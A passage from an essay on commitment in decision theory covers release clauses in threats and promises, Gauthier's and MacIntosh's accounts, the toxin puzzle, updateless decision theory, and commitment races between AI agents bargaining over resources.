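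Flood and Isard propose that the government follow a simple rule that people can easily check, but use discretion when something unusual happens. The government would then have to persuade the public that it would use discretion only in those cases.

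## How many exceptions can a commitment contain before it stops working?

When a threat or promise has exceptions, other people have to trust whoever made it not to stretch them, as with the rule that Flood and Isard proposed for monetary policy. An exception can prevent a misfire, but it may also give the other party less reason to believe the commitment.

### Can a goal contain exceptions too?

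A policy can list the circumstances in which it applies. MacIntosh's case of an attack that was "locked in", so that no threat could have prevented it, suggests that a changed goal can be just as precise. If the altered state simply wants to retaliate against anyone who attacks, it will retaliate here too, although its readiness to do so could not have deterred the attack.

MacIntosh concludes that the state should adopt a narrower preference, which is to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate would have deterred, and otherwise to want as little harm as possible. By "deter" he means only making an attack less likely, so an enemy that attacks may still have been deterrable. If the new preference cut the chance of an attack to 1 per cent and the enemy attacked anyway, the state would still retaliate. It would not retaliate if it had been wrong to think that the enemy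 could be deterred.

On the corrected version of MacIntosh's figures, readiness to retaliate cuts the expected harm from 50 units to 1. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is locked in and will ignore threats. A state that would retaliate against anyone can expect 10.9 units of harm (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100), and one with the narrower preference, which excludes retaliating against locked-in enemies, can expect 5.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50). The exception doesn't weaken deterrence, because the state would still retaliate against any enemy that threats could deter.

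The exception works only because MacIntosh stipulates that the enemy cannot choose whether it can be deterred. An enemy that could make itself undeterrable would have good reason to do so, since the exception would then protect it from retaliation. It would be certain to attack, and the expected harm would be 50 units, the same as with no deterrent. To prevent this, the state would have to exempt only attackers that had not made themselves undeterrable.

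MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, gives two accounts of what happens to the new desire when the state finds that its enemy was undeterrable. In the first, which he takes from Hume, a desire based on a false assumption disappears when the agent discovers the mistake. In the second, the state keeps its desire, but the desire only ever concerned attackers whom a threat could influence, so it doesn't apply to this enemy. The second account fits his theory better, because a desire that vanished along with its strategic justification would look much like a desire for retaliation as a means.

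In principle, a goal can contain any exception that a policy can. Take a policy with as many exceptions as you like, and define a utility function over complete histories of what happens:

u(h) = 1 if every act of the agent in history h is one the policy requires, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises this function will do exactly what the policy requires. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on agents that hurry to commit before others do, sets aside a similar trick, which counts "obeying the moral law" as a consequence of an act. Under that definition, everyone who acts morally is a consequentialist, so the word no longer distinguishes consequentialists from other people who act morally.

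### Cases nobody foresaw

The two kinds of commitment differ more in how they handle cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a state has committed to retaliating if its rival's missiles strike it, unless the launch was an accident. Terrorists then seize one of the rival's bases and fire a missile. The launch was not an accident, but the rival's government did not order it.

A state with a policy can ask what it would have decided, given its original values, if it had considered this case in advance. It would probably have made an exception, since terrorists who want a war would welcome retaliation. A state that has adopted the goal of retaliating against any deliberate strike by the rival's missiles no longer has those values. It has no reason to see the case as a gap in its goal, because the goal covers this strike.

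The state could have prepared for this by adopting a goal with the further condition that, in unforeseen cases, it would do what its original values would have recommended beforehand. That would remove most of the difference between the goal and the policy, but the condition, like a release clause, would have to be there from the start.

After an attack, the policy-follower has to ask which rule it would have chosen beforehand. If it instead asks which act would do least harm from now on, the answer is almost always not to retaliate, and its threat fails for the reason Vorobej gave. A rival may well doubt that a government under attack would keep these questions separate, especially when the second offers a way out. Being able to consult its original values can therefore make a government's threats less credible, even if it never uses that ability to escape a commitment.

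### What an exception costs

Gauthier's example of a risky exchange of help shows how a sensible exception can ruin a promise. The neighbour would have to help the farmer first. If the farmer then returns the help, he has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 8 and a 20 per cent chance of ending up with 0. With no exchange, he gets 5. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if there is no exchange.

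The farmer would naturally like to promise to return the help only if he is lucky. Gauthier points out that the neighbour would refuse:

| Farmer's promise | Worth to the neighbour if he helps | Does he help? | Worth to the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To return the help only if lucky | 0.8 × 10 = 8, less than 9 | No | 5 |
| To return the help whatever happens | 10 | Yes | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |

The neighbour does not need complete certainty. He gains from helping as long as the chance of getting help in return is above 90 per cent, so the promise can contain exceptions that cover up to 10 per cent of cases. Suppose the farmer and his neighbour agree to toss a coin if the farmer is unlucky, and to release him if it lands heads. He will then return the help 90 per cent of the time, which is just enough to make the neighbour indifferent. A farmer who accepts help without returning it ends up with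 10, so the promise is now worth 7.4 to him:

0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.4

Each extra percentage point of exceptions transfers 0.1 from the neighbour to the farmer. The neighbour gains only 1 from an unconditional promise, so with ten points of exceptions he gains nothing and has no reason to accept it. If the exchange had been worth more to him, the promise could have contained more exceptions.

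A severe threat can contain many exceptions and still deter. If a rival would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, the threat deters it as long as the rival thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 10 per cent. The threatening state could leave most attacks unanswered, provided the exceptions were random. But a single exception can defeat the threat if the rival can bring it about. If the state exempts accidents, for example, a rival able to disguise an attack as an accident would do so every time, however rare real accidents were.

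Parfit follows Gauthier in assuming that any exception would have made the captive's disposition to ignore threats less valuable to him. This would be true if the bomber could see that disastrous threats still worked. Parfit adds that if we let the captive make exceptions, we should let trustworthy people make similar ones, and Gauthier's defence of keeping promises would then fail.

### Gauthier's revised test

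In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier looks for a general rule for which commitments an agent should honour. He begins with the idea that a rational agent should choose only acts that are "intentionally compatible" with what it has already done, meaning that it could have done those earlier things while intending to do this one. Not using a plane ticket is compatible with having bought it, since someone could buy a ticket with no intention of flying, but breaking a promise is not compatible with having made it sincerely.

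As it stands, this rule is too strict. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for a very important interview. The meeting matters little to either of you. Gauthier thinks breaking the promise is clearly rational, but the rule forbids it.

He then considers requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were rational. This makes commitments too easy to escape. Suppose you offer $100 for something that you should have known the owner would sell for $50. Once you have it, you could call your offer irrational and refuse to pay. An owner who knew you thought this way would not hand it over, so you would miss a purchase worth making even at $100.

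In the version he settles on, you should honour a commitment if you expect to do at least as well by honouring it as you would have done had you never made one, even if breaking it would now be better still. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish and you should do whatever is best now. That may still be to keep your word, for instance because breaking it would damage your reputation.

| Commitment | Result of honouring it | Result of never having committed | Does the test support honouring it? |
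|---|---|---|---|
| Paying $100 for something worth at least that much to you | You have the object | You still have the $100 | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
| Keeping the meeting | You are unprepared for the interview | You are prepared | No |
| Returning the neighbour's help after bad luck | 0 | 5 | No |
| Letting the shared lane go to ruin | You have no usable lane | You maintain the lane alone | No |

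The last row shows why the test rules out most single threats. Carrying out a failed threat leaves an agent worse off than if it had never made the threat, unless it misjudged the costs. Gauthier still holds that a rational agent can intend only what it would be rational to do, so an agent that accepts this test cannot sincerely make such threats.

Gauthier now thinks that when the threat fails, the state learns that it was mistaken to believe that making the threat was its best option, even though it foresaw that the threat might fail. To retaliate would be to disregard what it has learned. A farmer whose neighbour has helped him learns nothing of this sort, because his assurance achieved what he wanted.

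This reasoning seems to blur the distinction between making a bad bet and losing a good one. The state would have done better not to make the threat that failed, but that doesn't show it misjudged the odds. The unlucky farmer is in the same position. Since he would not return the help after bad luck, under the test he can sincerely promise to return it only on condition that he is lucky. The neighbour refuses that promise, so the farmer gets 5 instead of 6.4.

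### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier recovers some of these lost opportunities by allowing an agent to judge a policy as a whole. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever its competitors cut their prices. Retaliating on one occasion may cost the firm more than it gains, even after counting the effect on its reputation. But the firm can compare its position with how it would have fared without the policy, not just without this one threat. If the policy has prevented enough price cuts, the firm is still better off after paying to retaliate against those it didn't prevent.

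The unlucky farmer could do the same if he made many such exchanges. If a fifth of them turned out badly, he would average 6.4 per exchange, compared with 5 if he never exchanged help. Over the whole series, the policy would leave him better off as long as fewer than three in eight exchanges turned out badly. He could therefore honour his word after bad luck and still pass the test. A farmer with only one harvest to exchange has no other gains to offset the loss.

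Parfit objects to principle B on the grounds that past benefits cannot justify a present harm. This objection seems to apply to a firm that has already profited from its policy and expects no more price cuts. It could also be hard to say where one policy ends and another begins. For example, a state might try to justify retaliation by counting it as part of a wider practice of keeping its word, which has benefited it for decades.

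Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. Suppose an agent will certainly lose 50 units if it makes no threat. A threat would prevent this loss 99 times in 100, but if it failed and the agent carried it out, the agent would lose 1,000. Making the threat reduces the agent's expected loss from 50 to 10. But after a failure, carrying out the threat leaves the agent 950 units worse off than if it had never made the threat, so the test supports carrying it out only if the rest of the policy has been worth at least that much.

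If the policy has been worth less, a rational agent would not carry out the threat, so it can't sincerely make the threat and takes the certain loss of 50. Gauthier accepts this result. He admits that an apocalyptic threat might save an agent from serious misfortune, but he doubts that any theory can make an agent's choices look best from every point in its life. He also suspects that threats might not be worthwhile at all among fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them.

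### MacIntosh's reply

MacIntosh objects that Gauthier's test protects an agent from an unlikely disaster by exposing it to a nearly certain one. In the deterrence dilemma, a state that refuses to make a threat will be attacked. Gauthier holds that the right way to deliberate is the one that makes the agent's life go best, so it seems odd to prefer a method that forbids making the threat when it is such a good bet.

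MacIntosh also denies that Gauthier's test separates promises from threats. An agent that makes the 80 per cent promise risks having to do something that will leave it worse off than if it had never committed, which is what Gauthier counts against threats. An agent that keeps an ordinary promise also gives up an advantage, since it could do better by breaking its word, and its only consolation is that it has gained overall. MacIntosh suggests that Gauthier's test amounts to requiring this consolation, and that an agent who uses it chooses commitments by limiting the worst possible outcome instead of maximising its expected outcome.

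MacIntosh concedes that intuition may not settle which approach is better, so he also argues that Gauthier's theory contradicts itself. A state could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting retaliation. The theory requires the state to do this, since refusing would be disastrous by the theory's own standard. But according to MacIntosh, the theory also forbids it, because the brainwashing would produce an intention to do something that is irrational under the theory.

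This charge is less convincing. By MacIntosh's own account, the brainwashed state would want to retaliate, so its intention could pass Gauthier's test when judged by its new desires. Gauthier could say that a state must not form the intention while it has its old desires, but may arrange to change them. He would then have to accept much of MacIntosh's theory, which is perhaps the more serious problem for him.

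MacIntosh also thinks that an argument like Vorobej's undermines even ordinary promises because, once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would do better to drop his intention to help in return. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapsed like this would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks the problem will recur as long as the farmer keeps his original desires.

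### When the other side can use the clause

Opponents can also plan around an exception. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs competing for a resource. Each can bind a successor agent to demand 60 per cent of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may do this before either discovers that the demands conflict.

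Each AI could include a release clause to avoid conflict, demanding 60 per cent unless the other turns out to have made an incompatible demand. But the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an AI might expect its opponent to see this clause and exploit it by demanding more, so it may keep its demand unconditional. If both AIs reason this way, they end up in the conflict that the clause would have prevented.

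The effect of an exception can depend on whether the opponent sees it in time. In an invented example, each AI can either insist on 60 or demand 60 with a clause under which it accepts 40 if the other insists. If neither insists, they get 50 each. If both insist, they fight and get nothing. An AI that sees its opponent's clause before choosing will insist, because it gets 60 instead of 50. If neither can see the other's choice, each can insist 20 per cent of the time, and neither would gain by changing that rate. They then fight in 4 per cent of cases and get 48 each on average.

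Now suppose they agree in advance that if both insist, they will accept smaller shares instead of fighting. This also makes it less risky to insist:

| What each gets if both insist | How often each insists | How often both insist | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |

In this example, they both do worse as the fallback gets gentler because they insist more often, much as insurance can make people careless. If they still insisted only 20 per cent of the time with a fallback of 30, they would average 49.2, which is better than any row in the table.

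DiGiovanni's agenda covers the danger that agents will demand more because they expect an agreement to soften conflict. One proposed safeguard requires each agent to make the same demands as if the other had refused to take part in the agreement, so that joining does not expose an agent to higher demands. But someone has to verify what the other agent's commitment would have required in circumstances that never arose. AIs that bind their successors to instructions others can audit might be able to show this, but two governments would find it much harder.

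### Waiting before a commitment binds

*Boomerang*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, would give parties time to discover a conflict before their commitments become final. They would register commitments with a shared system that records their order of arrival. For a fixed period, nobody is bound. Before that period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Under the basic rules, only the party that committed later may make this decision depend on what the other party decides.

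The proposal illustrates this with a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice commits to driving straight. A second later, before noticing her commitment, Bob does the same. Normally they would crash and lose 100 each. Under these rules, Bob has time to see that Alice was first, and he can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment". She keeps it, so he swerves and loses 20. In the example of the two AIs, whichever registered first would get 60 per cent and the other 40.

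This clause is harder to exploit than an ordinary promise to back down, because the order of registration determines who may use it. Bob cannot pressure Alice by announcing that he will drive straight on whatever happens, since anyone who learns of his sealed decision early can cancel his commitment. A further rule lets them bargain for a better outcome. Bob might offer to stop, pay Alice a small sum and publicly admit that she is the braver driver, if she stops too.

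A commenter on the post objected that a commitment one can withdraw is only a statement of intent, and that Alice would rather bind herself immediately. Another replied that she loses nothing by waiting, because her commitment becomes final before Bob's, so he will know he is second while he can still withdraw. That answers the objection as long as both use the system, but a party that could bind itself immediately by other means would still have reason to do so. *Boomerang* treats getting everyone to use the same system as the hardest part of the proposal.

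It also admits that Bob might refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness, or use a trusted go-between to make his decision credible too early. The delay makes it less dangerous for someone else to commit first, but the system still rewards whoever does, so everyone still has a reason to try. The delay also can't help with a mistake discovered only after the commitment has become final, or with a danger that ends years later.

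### Writing a usable release clause

A release clause should depend on something the other party cannot easily fake. "Unless the launch was an accident" is a reasonable exception, but it gives a rival a reason to stage an accident. The clause is safe only if staging one would hurt the rival more than an unpunished attack would benefit it. A state might therefore require more than an apology, such as the rival immediately standing down its remaining forces and letting investigators into the launch site, which a real attacker would be unwilling to do.

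Both sides also need to check whether the clause applies. MacIntosh's exemption for undeterrable attackers makes this difficult, because nobody can observe what an attacker would have done if the state had made no threat, and any attacker that hoped to avoid retaliation would claim to have been undeterrable. A state with a policy would be tempted to believe this claim, because its original values give it strong reason to avoid retaliating. Its rival can foresee the temptation and take the threat less seriously. A state that had adopted MacIntosh's narrower preference would probably judge the evidence more strictly, since it would not want to let a deterrable attacker escape retaliation.

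Finally, a commitment must not release the agent merely because the threat failed. In the deterrence dilemma, the exception in "Retaliate unless retaliation would do no good" applies after every attack, so a rival who understood this would have nothing to fear. Gauthier's test has the same effect on most single threats. With an exception for accidents, by contrast, the threat still covers most attacks, because most are not accidents.

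A state could meet all these requirements with a clause that ends its commitment once the rival has dismantled its missiles under joint inspection. The dismantling would be hard to fake, both sides could check it, and an attack would not bring it about. A fixed end date is even easier to check, and nobody can fake it. But a rival planning an attack can wait for the date to pass, so an end date suits only a danger that will be over by then whatever the rival does.

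## Do policies misfire too?

A conditional policy leaves an agent's values unchanged, so the agent may notice when following the policy has become pointless. But if it would drop the policy whenever that happened, a rival or partner who could see this would never have relied on it. People who defend such policies therefore accept that an agent will sometimes follow one knowing that it will only lose by doing so.

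### Drinking after the money has arrived

In Kavka's toxin puzzle the reason for the commitment ends on schedule, between midnight, when the scholar rewards the intention, and eight, when it is time to drink. Nobody needs deterring, and no neighbour is waiting for help in return. Suppose the million dollars is worth 100 to you and the day's illness costs you 10:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
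|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | 90 | 100 |
| You did not intend to | −10 | 0 |

Kavka thought that a rational person could not win the money. Not drinking is better by 10 in either row, and you know this at midnight. You can't intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do, so you get 0.

Gauthier replies that you can't choose a plan worth 100. You might sincerely intend to drink and later change your mind, but you can't choose both at midnight as one plan. The plans you can choose are worth 90 and 0. One could object that the weight of reasons changes over time, so that the whole plan matters most at midnight and the illness matters most at eight. Gauthier answers this objection in the case of the farmer's assurance, and his answer applies here too. If you can foresee at midnight that the illness will matter more to you at eight, you can't sincerely intend to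 drink.

McClennen reached a similar conclusion by comparing kinds of planner. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will want later and rejects any plan it would not carry out. It gets 0 from the scholar, unless it pays for something like Gauthier's couch and straps. A resolute chooser gets 90 without straps. McClennen argued that agents who care about results therefore have reason, by their own standards, to be resolute. Critics ask why the merits of last night's plan should count at eight, when the only results left to choose between are 90 and 100.

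It is not entirely clear what resolution involves. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) finds two ideas of it in McClennen's book. Sometimes it seems to be a power to bind oneself from within, and sometimes a way of letting past plans affect what is worth choosing now. On the first reading, the resolute drinker may differ little from someone with MacIntosh's reflex, while on the second, the drinker is free to stop but drinks anyway.

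The philosopher Michael Bratman wanted to keep what is sensible in resolution without concluding that one should drink the toxin. Under his no-regret condition, roughly, you should stick to a plan against your present inclination if you would later be glad you had stuck to it and would regret having given up. Someone who planned to stop after one drink, and now wants another, meets this condition because they will be glad the next morning that they stopped. Someone who planned to drink the toxin does not, because by the next evening they will have the million whether or not they drank, and if they drank they will wish they had skipped the illness.

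Drinking passes Gauthier's 1994 test because the test compares the drinker with someone who never formed the intention. Bratman compares the drinker with someone who formed it and then abandoned it. Bratman's condition ends a commitment as soon as the reason for it lapses, which is what one would want after a misfire. But anyone who knowingly accepts the condition can't win the million. A state that accepted it could not deter anyone by resolving to retaliate, and the farmer bound for Florida could not promise his help if he accepted it.

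### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

An updateless agent would drink the toxin, but it will also accept losses when it has received nothing in return. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, an imaginary being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

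| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Omega now explains all this and tells you that the coin landed tails. According to most theories of choice, you should keep your $100, since you can no longer get the $10,000. An updateless agent pays. It knows how the coin landed, but it chooses using the probabilities it had before the toss, which give paying an expected value of $4,950. It had not promised anything and may never have heard of Omega before.

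The agent's values never change. It would rather keep the $100 and knows that paying will bring it nothing, but it pays anyway. A state that retaliates as a matter of policy is in the same position.

A single loss of $100 is easy to accept for the sake of a good policy. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), by the decision theorist Abram Demski, makes the example harder by having Omega return every week with the same offer, based on the same toss. ("UDT" is updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai devised.) If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000, even though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails. Demski also replaces the coin with a digit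 of pi, which could never have been different, and the agent pays only because it once did not know the digit.

Demski considers a principle called "eventual learning", on which an agent may ignore what it has learned for a time but must eventually take every fact into account. Suppose this takes a year, and the agent pays Omega $5,200 in that time and then stops. On heads it would have received $520,000, so before the toss the policy was worth $257,400 on average. The delay works much like an end date in a commitment and has the same drawback. Judged before the toss, a policy with no end date would be worth even more on average, so the agent has a motive to remove the end date if it can. Demski offers the principle mainly to show what an updateless agent lacks, and does not insist that rational agents obey it.

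### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case in which the loss is as bad as possible. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice, tells an agent to choose as if it were determining what its decision procedure does everywhere, including inside a predictor's simulation of the agent.

You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. It put the bomb in the left box only if it expected you to take the right box. It made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions.

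Functional decision theory tells you to take the left box even though you can see the bomb in it. If you are the kind of agent that takes it, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the bomb out, so you save $100. Before the prediction, being that kind of agent is the better bet unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one, which here is the right box, because losing $100 is better than burning to death.

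Defenders of the theory reply that you lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour, and that losing does not show the bet was unwise. This is a good defence of the policy, but Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about whether such a defence also covers the act, and the bomb case adds little to the coconut case on that question. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a paper on functional decision theory, called the theory's advice in such cases "insane".

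*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the stalemate by giving up the claim that taking the left box is rational. (LessWrong is the forum where much of this theory developed.) The paper suggests that people can make one general commitment to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act, and keep it out of loyalty to their past selves. Its imagined narrator weeps and reaches for the right box, but finds that he can't betray himself, so he takes the left box and burns. This account makes taking the left box easier to understand, but it is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to become someone who will act irrationally.

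The essay's version also specifies that the predictor works out what you would do if you saw a bomb. MacAskill's version leaves unclear whether the simulated person sees one.

The error rate matters more than it may seem. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the story about the predictor is false and somebody put the bomb there regardless. Then being disposed to take the left box is a good bet only if burning to death would be less bad for you than losing $1 million, and most people would take the right box. If an agent gave this possibility too little weight when it settled its policy, it will burn because it misjudged the odds, which is harder to defend than burning through bad luck.

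### Policies chosen too early

Demski gives a stranger example of the same danger. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it will live on Earth or in a world of lizards. The lizards dislike updateless behaviour and would reward anyone whose policy was to refuse Omega's offer on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where paying was worth $4,950 before the toss. If the lizards' reward was larger than that, the agent will refuse, although it now knows that there are no lizards. A person would dismiss the lizards as a mistake, but an updateless agent still takes their reward into account when it acts.

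An agent could avoid this by learning more before it settled its policy. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) why it may be unwilling to wait. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, and calls them both bullies and cowards because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and yield to any threat they believe. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do, so each wants to commit before it has thought for long.

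The race Kokotajlo describes is about what each agent knows more than about time. Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, because what it learns may lead it to give in. Even careful thinking is dangerous if it lets an agent work out the other's commitment.

In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they have adopted different standards of fairness. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and go to war.

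An invented case shows how much these standards can differ. Two AIs have 100 units of energy to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first benefits equally from every unit, but the second can use only 50. Each AI's score, from 0 to 100, measures how close it comes to its best possible result.

| Standard | What it requires | First AI's energy | Second AI's energy | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
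| Nash | The largest product of the two scores | 50 | 50 | 50 and 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal scores, as high as possible | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 and 66.7 |

If the first AI judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and the second by Nash's, each will see the other as a bully, even though both are asking for what they consider fair. Both adopted their policies to avoid exploitation, and neither is trying to exploit the other, so both policies misfire. The AIs' goals may not have changed, and the war is a disaster for both by those goals.

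Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to hurry makes even intelligent agents commit before they are wise enough to foresee this and choose a better commitment. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine that she had been able to bind herself to that threat. He also admits that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

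### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. He proposes giving in some of the time and refusing the rest. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates his rule for two people dividing 10. One makes a demand, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. If you think 5 is fair and the other person demands 6, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. Their expected gain is then just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, so they would have done better to ask for 5.

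| Other person's demand | You accept just under | Their average gain | Your average gain | Average lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (always accept) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | just under 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 71% | just under 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 63% | just under 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 56% | just under 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Committing early to demand 9 gains the other person nothing, so they have no reason to rush to commit first. The rule also does fairly little damage when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the first AI in the energy example asks for 66.7 units and the second thinks 50 is fair, the second will still accept about three times in four, which is much better than certain war.

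In the other quarter of cases, the second AI refuses and loses 33.3 units that it wanted. When the demand was sincere and nothing could have changed it, the refusal serves no purpose. Mikhail Samin, who defends the rule in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, notes that an agent following it already accepts unfair offers as often as it can without making them profitable. So the agent can't reduce this waste by being more forgiving without making unfair offers profitable.

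The refusal also has to be final. Suppose the other person can demand 9, then ask for 5 if you refuse. If they get 9 five times in nine and 5 otherwise, they average 7.2 and you average 2.8. Rejecting only later offers that are unfair to you does not prevent this, because 5 is fair. One remedy suggested in the comments on Samin's essay is to reject the first offer from anyone who might make another, explain the rule to them, and treat their next offer as their last. But a commenter replies that people sometimes return with a better offer because they have learned something, such as that their alternative was worse than they thought. Refusing to reopen talks would lose some of these deals, because new information is often impossible to distinguish from a bargaining trick.

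A policy for dealing with threats can misfire in simpler ways. Other commenters ask whether an agent that never yields to threats would swerve to avoid a boulder, or pay its mortgage when the bank warns that it will otherwise repossess the house. Samin answers that it should do both, because the boulder is not trying to influence anyone and the bank would repossess the house in its own interest. But a bully has reason to make its threats look like these other dangers, so the agent has to judge where each danger came from, and it will sometimes be wrong.

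A deeper objection, from a commenter at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that Yudkowsky's rule assumes others will adapt to it. The rule gives them a reason not to make unfair demands, but they face the same choice and can commit to demanding 6 whatever you do, in the hope that you will adapt to them. If they have already committed, the rule still stops them from profiting, but it can't prevent the losses. There may be reasons why fairness would usually win, such as cooperation among potential victims, but the commenter doubts that these are strong enough to make the problem safe to ignore.

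### Can an agent learn without giving in?

Soto argues that being updateless does not solve most of these problems, because every agent faces a trade-off. If an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns about others, it can avoid a crash when they are stubborn, but this gives them a reason to be stubborn. If it ignores what it learns, others can't pressure it this way, but it may crash. It can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

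Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can safely learn, but said this leaves the harder question of which facts should affect its actions. The answer depends on what the agent believed before it met other agents, and two agents with different early beliefs may choose policies that clash. More intelligence may not help, because the other agents will be smarter too, and will find better ways to take advantage as well as to cooperate.

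Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent takes account of everything it works out by reasoning but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would have no motive to avoid thinking. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between reasoning and observation. He also thought other agents might keep exploiting those who reason further, unless nearly everyone adopted the same compromise.

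The dispute is about how likely capable agents are to coordinate, and neither side has a proof. But Soto's weaker claim seems right. An agent can't use the rule "choose the policy that looked best at the start" to determine whether its starting beliefs were good enough to rely on.

### Revising a policy without abandoning it

Some early mistakes happen because an agent never thought of a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way to correct them. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it estimates what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under the corrected probabilities, as far as its past actions allow, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps its original policy.

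Their example is a game of chicken. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and nothing if she goes straight while the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict her policy and moves first. Alice adopts the policy of always going straight, because a normal driver who predicts this will swerve. Then she sees the other car coming straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve.

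Alice now has to decide how likely she should have thought it that she would meet a reckless driver. If the answer is p, going straight has an expected cost of 10p and swerving costs 1, so she should swerve if p is above 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, the policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Cost against a normal driver | Cost against a reckless driver | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
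| Closed-minded: always go straight | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Open-minded: swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An open-minded Alice is still updateless. If she decides that p should have been 5 per cent, she goes straight and crashes, even though she can work out that the other driver must be reckless, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. Open-mindedness lets her correct the policy for a possibility she overlooked, but if the policy still looks good after the correction, she follows it.

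It also gives others a new way to exploit her. A normal driver who knows that she will swerve at the thought of reckless drivers can go straight on purpose to make her think of them. This is why she loses 1 to normal drivers in the table, while a closed-minded Alice loses nothing. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that revises its policy only when doing so would not expose it to such tricks. In this game, that agent never swerves, so it crashes into every reckless driver. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best after the correction, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

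Soto thinks this leaves his trade-off in place and only identifies some partial commitments that look sensible given what people now know about game theory. A commenter defending the proposal answers that an agent can stop being open-minded if it knows a specific reason why open-mindedness would harm it, and that without such a reason it has no grounds for closing its mind.

### Letting possibilities bargain

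An agent may also have thought of a possibility but started with a poor estimate of how likely it is. Demski argues that an agent can reasonably doubt its own starting probabilities, and that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". One objection is that the agent has nothing better to go on, and that an agent which departed from updateless choice would want to change itself back. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had shown that updateless agents would keep their way of choosing if they could change it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility would keep theirs, covering several versions of updateless choice.

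*Geometric UDT* (2025) presents Demski's own proposal. In its example, people build a powerful AI without knowing whether they really value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the AI will find out which is correct within three seconds. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Under either set of values, what the AI would have done if the other set had been correct matters as much as what it actually does.

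| AI's policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

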